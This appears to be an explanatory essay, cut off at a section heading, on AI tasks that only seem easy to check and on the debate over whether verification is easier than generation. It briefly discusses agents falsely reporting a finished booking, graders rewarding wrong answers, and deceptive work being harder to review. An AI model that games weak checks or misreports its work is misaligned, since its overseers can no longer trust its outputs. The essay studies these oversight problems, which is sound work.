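# Tasks that only appear easy to verify, and how they mislead oversight of AI

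## What it means to check an AI's work

AI systems write computer programs, translate documents, summarise meetings and run errands such as booking travel. Each finished piece of work is an output, and before anyone relies on it, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough to use. A check is whatever a person or a program does to reach that decision. It may be a glance, an hour of careful reading, or a test that runs in a fraction of a second.

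Producing an output and checking it are separate jobs. To book a flight, an AI agent (a system that can take actions with software tools as well as write text) has to search timetables, compare fares, fill in forms and pay. The traveller only has to find out whether the booking worked. Much of the training and supervision of AI relies on the hope that checking is easier than producing. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei claims this only for some tasks.

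The errors a check can catch depend on what the checker examines. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide to testing, uses flight booking to distinguish what an agent says from what it has done. The agent may end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation. Reading the message takes seconds but catches only the failures the agent reports. Looking in the database also catches a booking that never went through. To catch a reservation for the wrong date, the checker must compare it with the original request.

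The traveller needs a seat on the right flight. This is the target property, meaning what the person relying on an output needs to be true of it. Checking the message covers the least of this property, checking the database entry covers more, and the comparison with the request covers the most. Each check also takes more effort than the one before.

Someone also has to choose which property of the work to check, and that choice determines what counts as an error. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checking, gives the example of a correct mathematical answer that a model reached through faulty steps. The output is right if only the final answer matters, but wrong if the reasoning has to be valid. The same check can therefore look excellent or poor depending on what people want from the work.

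### What a check compares, and how it fails

Most checks compare the output with a reference. For a mathematics exercise, the reference may be an answer key, and for a program it may be a test suite, which is a set of inputs with their expected results. For a translation, it is the source text. For the minutes of a meeting, it is a recording if someone made one, and otherwise the attendees' memories. A good reference can make a slow check fast. As Wei observes, anyone can mark a competition problem with the answer key at hand.

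References also contain errors. Gupta and Joshi report that about a fifth of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of human verdicts on the steps of mathematical solutions, are wrong. Even with a correct reference, the comparison can fail. A program that matches text character by character will treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. One audit in their survey tested four configurations of widely used checking software on rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

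So a check can fail in two directions. Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and someone checks them all:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong outputs | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| All outputs | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the check accepts, here 6 out of 20, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. (Papers on automatic grading usually call a miss a "false positive", because the check gave a positive verdict, and a false alarm a "false negative".)

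When most outputs are right, overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a check catches errors. The check in the table gives the correct verdict 90 times out of 100, but accepting everything unread would give the correct verdict 80 times out of 100, with a miss rate of 100%. The miss rate also differs from the risk that a user runs, which depends on how many of the outputs were wrong in the first place. Somebody who uses only the accepted outputs in the table gets 6 wrong ones among 82, about 7%. If half of the outputs had been wrong and both rates had stayed the same, about 24% of the accepted ones would be wrong.

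Real checks show both kinds of failure, in very different proportions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker that accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. A language model doing the same job accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The miss rate also depends on the source of the errors. One checker in the survey, which worked without a reference answer, missed 32% of wrong outputs from a weak model, and the same checker missed 83% when the model producing them was stronger.

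Whether false alarms or misses matter more depends on the use. A false alarm wastes good work, but people often discover it because whoever receives the rejected output has a reason to look again. Nobody has that reason when a check accepts bad work, so misses can accumulate for a long time before anyone notices. As a result, people who judge a check by its visible mistakes tend to overestimate how good it is.

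### Where checks enter the life of an AI system

Developers check a model's outputs while they train it and again when they test the finished model. Users check outputs when they use the model for work. In training and testing, the grader is the person, program or model that scores the outputs.

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. Developers then train it further to make it useful, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022:

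1. Developers teach the model to respond to instructions, using examples of questions with good answers.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give any piece of text a score for how good it is.
3. The first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that it produces highly scored answers more often.

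People check the answers in the second step. In the third, the reward model replaces them, because no team of people could read so many answers. Both steps leave a gap between the score and the target property. People can prefer a well-written answer that is wrong, and the reward model only estimates what people would prefer. Lambert describes the resulting score as "at best a proxy objective".

The other main method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, trains the model on problems whose answers a program can score, so it doesn't need human preferences. The name dates from late 2024, and the model DeepSeek-R1 made the technique popular soon afterwards. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) shows how the scoring works across several subjects, with each response scored 1 or 0. For mathematics and logic, a program extracts the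 final answer from a marked place in the response, tidies its format and matches it against the reference answer. For code, the program runs the tests and gives a 1 only if every test passes. Science answers vary too much in wording for either approach, so a small language model judges whether the response agrees with the reference answer.

The training algorithm then turns these scores into changes in the model. In a common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model attempts the same problem several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

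advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. If the model makes eight attempts and the grader accepts two, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If one of the two accepted attempts is wrong, it still gets +1.7. The algorithm receives no information about the answers beyond the grader's verdicts, and as Gupta and Joshi note, it amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

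*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, recommends automatic graders because they cost almost nothing to run and return the same score every time. It adds that they are hard to game "when the proxy equals the goal". That condition is hard to meet because the program's test must match the target property exactly, and a grader's low cost is no evidence that it does.

Once a model is finished, developers and outside testers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with graders. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source project. According to Anthropic, a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking the tests that succeeded before. A model's score is inflated when the grader accepts a bad solution (a miss) and lowered when it rejects a good one (a false alarm).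 An audit of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, found a typical source of false alarms. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, a good script can fail.

Anthropic advises developers to write a reference solution for each task, a known working answer that passes all the graders. This is sensible, but it mainly guards against graders that reject correct work, since it shows that they accept at least one right output. To learn how many wrong outputs the graders accept, developers would have to collect wrong outputs and test them.

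The last checks take place at work, where a user accepts an output, sends it back or throws it away. Some tools require the user to approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, does this by default, though Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how experienced users more often let it run and step in when something looks wrong. Researchers call acting on a wrong output overreliance, which is a slightly unfair name when the user did check but the check could not have caught the error.

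### Supervising work that people cannot easily judge

Human feedback helps only as long as people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the field of research that tries to keep supervision working beyond that point. The textbook chapter *Oversight* describes the field's goal as giving accurate feedback on tasks too complex for even the best human experts to evaluate unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal more generally as finding procedures that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own work to help a person assess it.

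*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares two definitions of scalable oversight. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, so the constraint is people's time. Bowman and colleagues (2022) were concerned with people's ability to supervise systems that might outperform them at most of the skills a task requires. Bodkin and colleagues expect time to run out first, because AI may produce more work than reviewers can check long before it produces work that experts can't understand. They also know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses scalable oversight procedures in production.

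Their argument is stronger now that AI agents can complete longer tasks. The research organisation METR measures agents by their time horizon, which is the length of task an agent should complete successfully half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that time horizons rose from about four minutes for a model released in March 2024 to 12 hours for one released two years later. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* now warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. These figures describe how hard the tasks are. Agents usually finish them several times faster than people do, so a reviewer can receive a day's worth of work in much less than a day.

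The reviewer also knows less about how the work was done. A programmer who writes a function herself knows which shortcuts she took. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), users made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of about ten actions and 2,400 words of output. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this overstates the gain in productivity. More code means more to review, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that many proposed changes get "skims rather than deep reads". People in this position use whatever check is quick, which may let through many of the errors that matter. The main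 examples are code that passes its tests, translations judged by people who cannot read both languages, and summaries checked against memory.

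## Is checking easier than producing?

People who hand work to an AI system, check it quickly and then use it are relying on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. For the tasks that matter, checking an output costs less than producing it.
2. The cheap check tracks the target property, so an output that lacks the property will fail.
3. The overseer, meaning whoever is responsible for accepting the work, really does the check.
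4. Therefore anyone can trust delegated work once it has passed.

The conclusion needs all three premises, because an easy check can still miss the errors that matter, and even a good check catches nothing if nobody carries it out. Later sections cover those two possibilities. AI researchers have argued about the first premise, under the slogan "verification is easier than generation", since at least 2022.

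For the premise to make sense, "producing" has to mean production by the overseer. An AI system writes hundreds of lines of code in seconds, so no human check costs less than the AI's own work. The software researcher Martin Monperrus calls this mismatch the AI asymmetry problem, and expects reviewers who face it to end up approving whatever arrives. But someone who is deciding whether to delegate compares the check with doing the job herself. Suppose the job would take her 10 hours, a check takes 2, and the AI's attempts cost nothing. If she accepts half of what she checks, she needs two checks on average, or 4 hours, to get one accepted output. If she accepts one in ten, she needs 20 hours and should have done the job herself. Delegation saves time only if

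cost of one check ÷ share of outputs accepted < cost of doing the job oneself

So a check can take a fifth of the effort of the work and still take too much. The formula also counts every accepted output as good, which is the second premise.

### P versus NP

Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1000-digit prime numbers and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible, and internet security depends on this difference.

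Computer scientists have a general theory of such gaps. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. If the question is whether a large sudoku grid has a solution, the certificate is a completed grid, which a program can check by going through the rows, columns and blocks. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem directly. If P ≠ NP, some problems have a quick check but no quick method of solution. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, though the question was still open in December 2026.

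Checking a completed grid is easier than filling it in, but the same may not hold when an overseer checks an AI's work. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), objects to generalising from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. People who do this have selected problems for being easy to check, so they can conclude only that checking is easier than producing among those problems, which Wentworth calls "rather a less impressive claim". Even that claim is too strong, because NP includes all of P, where both are easy. P ≠ NP is also a statement about how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with the size of the input, so nobody can use it to work out how long a reviewer needs for a 400-line program.

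One commenter on the post defends the analogy with a small theorem. For any fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer never has to be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore the evidence and rerun the solver's algorithm. This is correct, but an overseer who repeats the whole job saves no work by delegating it.

### Writing a program that halts

Wentworth also points out that writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops, is easier than checking whether a program halts. A program that prints a single word and ends is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly decide whether every possible program halts.

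Suppose a perfect checker existed that could always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D then runs for ever if the checker's answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong about D and cannot be perfect.

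The example compares producing one program of the producer's choice with being able to check every possible program. Several commenters point out that an overseer only has to judge the particular outputs in front of her. Many of those are easy to judge. For instance, a program without loops or recursive calls always halts, and a reader can see at a glance that it has none.

An overseer can also refuse to judge hard cases. One commenter compares the task to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It is hard to tell whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies, but whoever ordered it can ask for a taller one. Similarly, an overseer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a new one. A second commenter suggests that she require a proof with the program and send back any proof that is too hard to follow.

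Another example from the same discussion is the semiprime, a product of two primes. Anyone can make a large one by multiplying, but as far as anyone knows, someone who receives only the product has to factor it to be sure that it is a semiprime. This reverses Cook's example, because the output is easier to produce than to check. The check becomes easy if the producer also hands over the two primes. How hard it is to check an output therefore depends on what comes with it, and an overseer can often insist on getting more.

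These replies defeat the halting example as an argument against delegation in general. But an overseer who sends back everything she cannot follow accepts a smaller share of the outputs and may lose the time she hoped to save. The replies also assume that she knows when she has failed to follow something. A defender of Wentworth's post raised the case of an adversary who looks for cases that "fool not only my verifier, but myself", such as a program that seems obviously safe and isn't. The critic who had proposed asking again expected that somebody could point out the trick and that the overseer would then see it. The critic cited the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had shown them where to look. The defender answered that people would not notice the examples that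 really fooled them, so a shortage of known examples proves little. That is a fair point about finding such cases by chance, but researchers can also plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

The two sides were partly discussing different tasks. One bad input is enough to show that a program is faulty, but a checker has to cover all inputs to show that it never fails. The critic had claimed only that people can easily confirm a correct report of a security hole. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, makes the same point about a large codebase, where a person can confirm a bug that a second model has pointed out far more easily than find it unaided. Debate and several other oversight methods build on this difference. But a user who wants to rely on the program needs to know that no serious fault remains, and as another commenter objected, fixing one reported problem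 after another does not establish that.

### Fridges, air conditioners and contracted code

Wentworth (2024, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*) thinks that most of his disagreements about AI with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF, come from one difference. Christiano considers checking generally easy and therefore considers delegation workable. Wentworth disagrees, and his examples come from ordinary life. When he picks a random object in his house, such as the keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researches it in depth, he usually finds it bad in ways he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't see these faults, so manufacturers have no reason to fix them. He gives the example of a chair, desk and screen that hold his neck at a slightly awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts later he has to work out why.

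Wentworth's best-known case is an air conditioner. In *Preregistration* (2022), he describes the top-rated new model on Amazon, a portable unit that blows cool air into the room but also draws hot air into the house from outside. Buyers feel the cool air and do not connect the machine with the heat elsewhere. He then tested how much a second hose, which fixes this, would improve the cooling. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports a much smaller difference than anybody had guessed. But after an hour with the machine off, the room had not warmed to near the outdoor temperature, so the other measurements had probably not settled either, or cooler rooms next door were affecting them. The test therefore did not establish how large the fault is, even though Wentworth knew exactly what to look for. This supports his view that checking is hard, but it weakens his claim to know how bad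 the products around him are.

Other people in the discussion find the household examples beside the point. One of them can tell that a water bottle is watertight and that a pepper grinder grinds pepper, but could make neither. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replies that the claim at issue is that checking is easier than producing, whereas Wentworth has attacked the claim that checking is easy. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against the claim at issue only if the buyer could build a better refrigerator with less effort than it takes to find the flaw. Shah is right about the first premise as it stands, but the household goods are evidence against the second premise, because in each case the buyer's quick check missed something she cared about.

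A commenter addressed as Mark objects that Wentworth slides from claiming that some properties are hard to check to claiming that most important ones are. Wentworth answers that even one such property matters if people's survival depends on it, and he gives strategic deception by an AI system as a possible example. He adds that people can usually outsource whatever they can easily check, so the properties they can't check become the bottleneck. How much one unchecked property matters depends heavily on the stakes. A buyer can live with an awkward chair, and the stakes of most delegated work are closer to that than to those of a system that could kill its users.

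Mark also denies that Christiano holds the view Wentworth attributes to him, since Christiano thinks it is hard to tell whether a job candidate is any good. Christiano did not reply in the thread. In his short posts on the same forum, Shah similarly likens AI-driven alignment research to hiring people more competent than oneself, where one risk is hiring "someone whose work looks good but only because you are bad at evaluating ...".

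When commenters brought up P and NP again, Wentworth replied that most real problems are outside NP, and gave these examples:

- A shopper wants the fridge that is best by her own long-term values. She cannot write down a test for this, and could not recognise a correct proof of it either, because she doesn't understand her values well enough to judge the proof's assumptions.
- A hundred workers each make one part of an expensive product that can be tried only once, and the product fails. A worker who made one connector cannot tell, even afterwards, whether he did his job properly.
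- A contractor delivers a large piece of C code. The client needs to know that it does what she wants and has no security holes. Software for proving such things exists, but stating what she wants in its language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

A commenter objected that choosing a fridge is not outside NP in the sense that a very hard computation is. NP classifies mathematically defined problems, and nobody has defined this one. If the shopper could write a formula that scored each fridge, a computer could pick the best immediately. But she can't state the property she is looking for, and more computing power would not help her do so. Theorems about complexity therefore cannot settle the dispute.

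Whether checking is easier also depends on the size of the delegated piece. A programmer in the thread says that when a colleague takes over halfway and writes the next step, he gets so lost that he would have been better off doing it himself. He can review a colleague's complete change much faster than he could have written it. But he can tell whether the feature was worth building only from the whole project plan, or from how customers use it months later. An engineer with 45 years of experience adds that some ideas, such as zeppelins and supersonic airliners, looked good until companies had built and sold them, which sometimes took decades.

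### Leike's case for evaluation

Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, gives the fullest defence of the premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He wanted AI systems to do alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating it, which makes sense only if evaluating is easier. Besides NP, he points to spectators who can see who is winning a match they could never play, customers who compare smartphones they could never build, and companies that assess employees in a fraction of the time the employees spend working. He argues that if assessment didn't work, companies that skipped it would outcompete the others.

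Some of this evidence has the same weakness as the argument from NP. As Leike himself says, a sport is worth watching only if the audience can tell who is ahead, so popular sports are selected for being easy to judge. He also says the principle fails for nutritional supplements. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out what is in them, and low-quality products often flood the market.

Research is the harder and more relevant case. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours by Leike's estimate, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet when the conference had two committees judge the same papers, they agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject. For papers rated good enough for a talk, he puts the agreement on acceptance at 94%. Much of the 77% agreement could arise by chance, since two committees that each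 accepted a random quarter of the papers, roughly the conference's acceptance rate, would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers can also agree and be wrong together. Leike accordingly concludes only that the principle holds at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. Finding out whether such a paper advances knowledge may take far more than 12 hours.

Leike's fallback argument is that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and human research would be in trouble as well. A commenter on one of his earlier essays, in the thread *A minimal viable product for alignment*, expects instead that people will accept bad proposals too readily, because informal arguments often hide their flaws. The commenter's example is AES, a widely used encryption standard. Cryptographers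 spent decades learning which attacks a cipher must withstand, and designing AES may have taken a tenth of that effort. If learning how to check counts as part of checking, then checking took more effort than designing. Another participant found it obvious that recognising a good cipher is still easier than inventing one, even though experts make mistakes. Both can be right, because the second participant counts only the effort of using expertise that already exists.

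Leike joined that thread and separated two versions of his claim. The strong version is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. This would have to be true to justify trusting every proposal that passes evaluation, but Leike thinks it is unlikely. He is optimistic about the weak version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

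Wentworth's side of the dispute also appears there as a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible texts would strike a reviewer as promising proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of these are correct. A system that picked among them at random would be right once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. A critic replied that the same reasoning would imply that human researchers almost never produce correct proposals, yet they sometimes do, because they don't choose at random. In the critic's view, fooling a reviewer is clearly easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but good work soon becomes the easier way to pass when the evaluation is long and includes informed critics. If so, the effort of checking in the first premise should be that of the long evaluation.

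Leike himself gives exceptions in which checking is harder than producing. Writing one's signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that the encrypted file shows a dog. He warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. When code might be malicious, reviewers cannot simply run it to see what happens, and he concedes that rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

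### Verifier's law

Where Leike wants to know which work people can supervise, Wei asks which tasks AI will learn to do. His "verifier's law" states that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
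4. The result of the check corresponds as closely as possible to the quality of the solution.
5. The check can rank solutions from better to worse, beyond a plain pass or fail.

The reason is that a fast check with a clear score lets the training algorithm make many small corrections, each based on a lot of information. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves candidate solutions by guessing and checking. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one, meets all five conditions.

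Wei also gives counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following somebody else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one. Other checks take much longer than the task itself. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but learning whether it is good for people would take years. Preparation can reduce the work of later checks, but not always to almost nothing. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones helps, but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up.

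As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most proposed benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark without the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. Tasks that are hard to check are therefore mostly missing from this evidence, much as they are missing from NP. The law may well be true, but the popular benchmarks don't show how much of the work people want done meets its conditions.

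The fourth condition matters most for trust, because a check can be fast, run on thousands of outputs at once and give a fine-grained score while measuring the wrong thing. For example, a layperson can see that the photos on the Instagram website load, but not whether strangers can read her private messages. Yet Wei uses the site as an example of easy verification, writing that any layperson can quickly verify whether it works properly, although engineers need years to build it.

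Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, sorts tasks so as to avoid this confusion. He lists whether code passes a specific test as easy to verify, and whether code fulfils a specification as hard. The program may be the same in both cases, so how hard code is to check depends on which property is being checked. Checking is easier than producing for many combinations of task and target property, including most of the everyday ones that make people confident in the slogan. For any other combination, someone has to measure how much effort it takes to check thoroughly enough to catch the errors that matter.

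## When a task looks easier to check than it is

Casting out nines is a quick way to check multiplication done by hand. People add up the digits of each number, then the digits of that sum, until a single digit is left. In 347 × 28 = 9,716, the factors reduce to 5 and 1, and the answer reduces to 5. Since 5 × 1 = 5, the answer passes. If somebody miscopies it as 9,176, it still passes, because swapping two digits doesn't change their sum. The check accepts about one in nine wrong answers if the errors are random, and every answer whose only mistake is a pair of swapped digits. To catch swapped digits, somebody has to do the multiplication again.

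A clerk who knows this can still use the method to weed out bad answers. A clerk who takes it for proof will send out wrong invoices and feel sure of them. Some of the work that people hand to AI systems puts them in the position of the overconfident clerk. Such a task is seemingly easy to check, which means that four conditions hold:

1. The usual check costs little compared with doing the task.
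2. It has a high miss rate for the errors that matter to whoever relies on the output.
3. A check that would catch most of those errors costs much more.
4. The people who rely on the usual check don't know this, and treat an accepted output as a correct one.

The second condition counts only errors that matter, because a check can have a low overall miss rate and still miss most of them. Suppose 95 of 100 faulty reports contain spelling mistakes and the other five contain a wrong figure. A spelling checker that flags the 95 has an overall miss rate of 5%, but it misses all of the wrong figures. Whether a miss rate is "high" depends on the stakes, since a rate that is harmless for restaurant tips would be alarming for drug doses.

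Under the fourth condition, a task stops being seemingly easy to check once somebody measures the miss rate and tells everyone, even though the check is no better than before. It becomes an openly hard-to-check task, one that everyone involved knows is very hard or impossible to check. This is progress, because people who know that a check is weak can get a better one, use the output only where mistakes do little harm, or do the job themselves.

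According to *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks for AI, a task that really is easy to check needs a program that is almost certain to detect errors and accept correct solutions. The guide also suggests testing whether a task description is clear enough by having two experts each write a checking program from it. Any solution that passes one program should also pass the other. If the programs disagree, the description leaves something unspecified. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both experts may have overlooked the same error.

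### Sudoku, multiplication and a diet

Someone who checks only the rows of a completed sudoku will accept many wrong grids, but a full check takes only a few minutes by hand and no noticeable time by computer. Sudoku therefore fails the third condition, and a person who accepts a wrong grid has merely been careless with a task that is easy to check.

How hard it is to check a long multiplication depends on the tools available. With a computer, repeating the calculation takes almost no effort. By hand, multiplying two 900-digit numbers takes 810,000 single-digit multiplications, while casting out nines takes about 3,600 single-digit additions, so the task seems easy to check to a clerk who trusts the quick method. By contrast, in Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers, redoing the sum takes fewer steps than casting out nines, which requires adding up all the digits.

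A quick check with a high miss rate is not always a problem, though. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), a study of language models that check solutions, contrasts sudoku with multiplying matrices (large grids of numbers), which it treats as having no shortcut for the checker. But there is one, called Freivalds' algorithm. To check that A × B = C, a program multiplies both sides by the same random column of zeros and ones and compares the results, which takes far fewer steps than multiplying A by B. A wrong C may slip through up to half the time. But each new random column is an independent chance to catch it, so ten columns miss fewer than one wrong product in a thousand. The third condition fails here too, because the better check is the quick one repeated.

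Whether a task is easy, openly hard or only seemingly easy to check depends on both the property being checked and the person checking it. Anyone can find out in minutes whether a diet plan contains nuts. The plan's effect on health takes years to learn, and most people know this, so that property is openly hard to check. But if a man follows the plan for two weeks, loses some weight and concludes that it is healthy, the same property is only seemingly easy for him to check.

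### Other ways for a task to be hard to check

Tasks that people call "hard to verify" often have little else in common. Some are merely expensive to check. *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes a model that searches a million PDF files for a particular table and copies out one number from each. To check an answer, somebody has to open the file, find the table and read the number. This is tedious, but it works, and the cost is obvious. A manager can pay for it, or check a few hundred files and estimate how accurate the rest are.

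Other tasks that are openly hard to check can't be judged reliably today, however much anyone spends. Waiting solves the problem for some of them, such as a six-month forecast, which anyone can check once the six months have passed. But experts may still disagree about a proposed research direction years later.

The same article sorts tasks by whether checking takes less effort than solving, and its examples show how easily the usual check can be mistaken for a full one. It classes code as easy to verify because one can compile and run it, although it adds that tests verify larger systems only "to an extent". It classes translation as hard to verify because "to really verify" a paragraph one would have to translate it. It therefore judges code largely by the check people ordinarily use, and translation by a thorough one. A thorough check would move much code into the hard group, while translation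 would count as easy under the ordinary check, since the client just reads it.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classifies tasks by what information determines the answer. In a fully verifiable task, the input alone is enough. In an ideally verifiable task, the checker also needs some missing context, such as a recording that would settle what somebody said at a meeting. In an unverifiable task, no further context would settle the answer. These categories help identify what information a checker lacks, but not whether she knows she lacks it, and a checker who is sure she remembers the meeting won't ask for the recording.

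The post *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task "fuzzy" to the degree that it is hard to evaluate, either because the goal is unclear or because nobody can easily tell whether a clear goal has been met. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) uses the word more narrowly. It calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on it, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as judging whether a picture contains a bus, which people can do even if they can't say exactly how. A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task is one on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and the paper argues that research on making AI safe is full of such tasks.

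Tasks that only seem easy to check differ from hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks in two ways. First, they can have clear criteria. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among the crisp tasks, and a program that computes the wrong average is wrong by anybody's standard, whether or not a test reveals it. Second, they have a better check that people could use if they knew they needed it, whereas even an expert with plenty of time may judge a fuzzy task badly.

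The two groups overlap when people trust flawed judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium in which physicists once thought light travelled. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. If they had known that their agreement was such weak evidence, they would have recognised that the question was hard to check.

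### Why a weak check seems good enough

One cause is a check that covers only some cases. Tests try a limited number of inputs, and users will supply others. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 100 randomly chosen tests miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), yet passing all 100 still looks thorough. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, describes the same weakness in numerical checks of mathematical claims. The agents ran each simulation with a single seed, the number that determines which random values the computer draws. A false claim can hold for one seed and fail for others. The author also warns that a checker who tries to break a claim and fails has not certified it, because she has ruled out only the attacks she tried.

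In other cases the checker has the right reference but can't read it. Someone who buys a translation from a language she doesn't know can't check it against the source text, so she compares it with her idea of good English. Questions of fact pose a similar problem. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, checking a recalled fact takes essentially the same knowledge as supplying it, so a person who had to ask will struggle to judge the reply unaided. An expert may find the same output easy to judge, but a better check then means paying for the expert.

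Work that is checked against memory can also become harder to check with time, unlike forecasts, which become easier. An hour after a meeting, someone who was there can check the minutes fairly well from memory. Three weeks later, reading them takes her just as long, but she catches fewer errors because she has forgotten who promised what. She may not notice that she is catching less, since she no longer remembers that there was a promise to check.

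Omissions are hard to catch for a different reason, because they leave nothing in the output to inspect. A reader can confirm that every sentence of a 200-word summary is true and still not notice that it left out a decision. To find the omission, she has to go through the source and check whether each important point appears in the summary. At 250 words a minute, reading the summary takes less than a minute, while reading a 10,000-word transcript takes 40. The time needed to look for omissions grows with the length of the source, whereas the time needed to look for false statements grows mostly with the length of the output.

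Finally, people take fluency as a sign of accuracy. Cunningham separates internal properties, which depend on human judgement, from external ones, which depend on facts about the world. How well a paragraph reads is an internal property that a reader can judge by reading it, but the truth of its claims is external and usually takes much more work to establish. Good writing by a person is some evidence of care, because writing well takes effort. A language model writes fluently whether or not it is right, so its fluency is much weaker evidence.

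The post *“Messy” tasks vs. hard-to-verify tasks* describes this confusion in the case of writing advice. Its author had found language models useful for comments on drafts, including a fairly complex philosophical one, and wondered whether this showed that they were good at hard-to-verify tasks, but concluded that it probably did not. A writer can easily tell whether a suggestion seems reasonable to her, but that may be only weakly related to whether it will leave her readers better informed. Bowkis and colleagues, by contrast, treat writing as an easy-to-supervise task on which people give reliable feedback. That is plausible if the aim is prose that readers like, but their approval is a much weaker check on whether the writing gives them more accurate views.

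### How many accepted outputs are wrong

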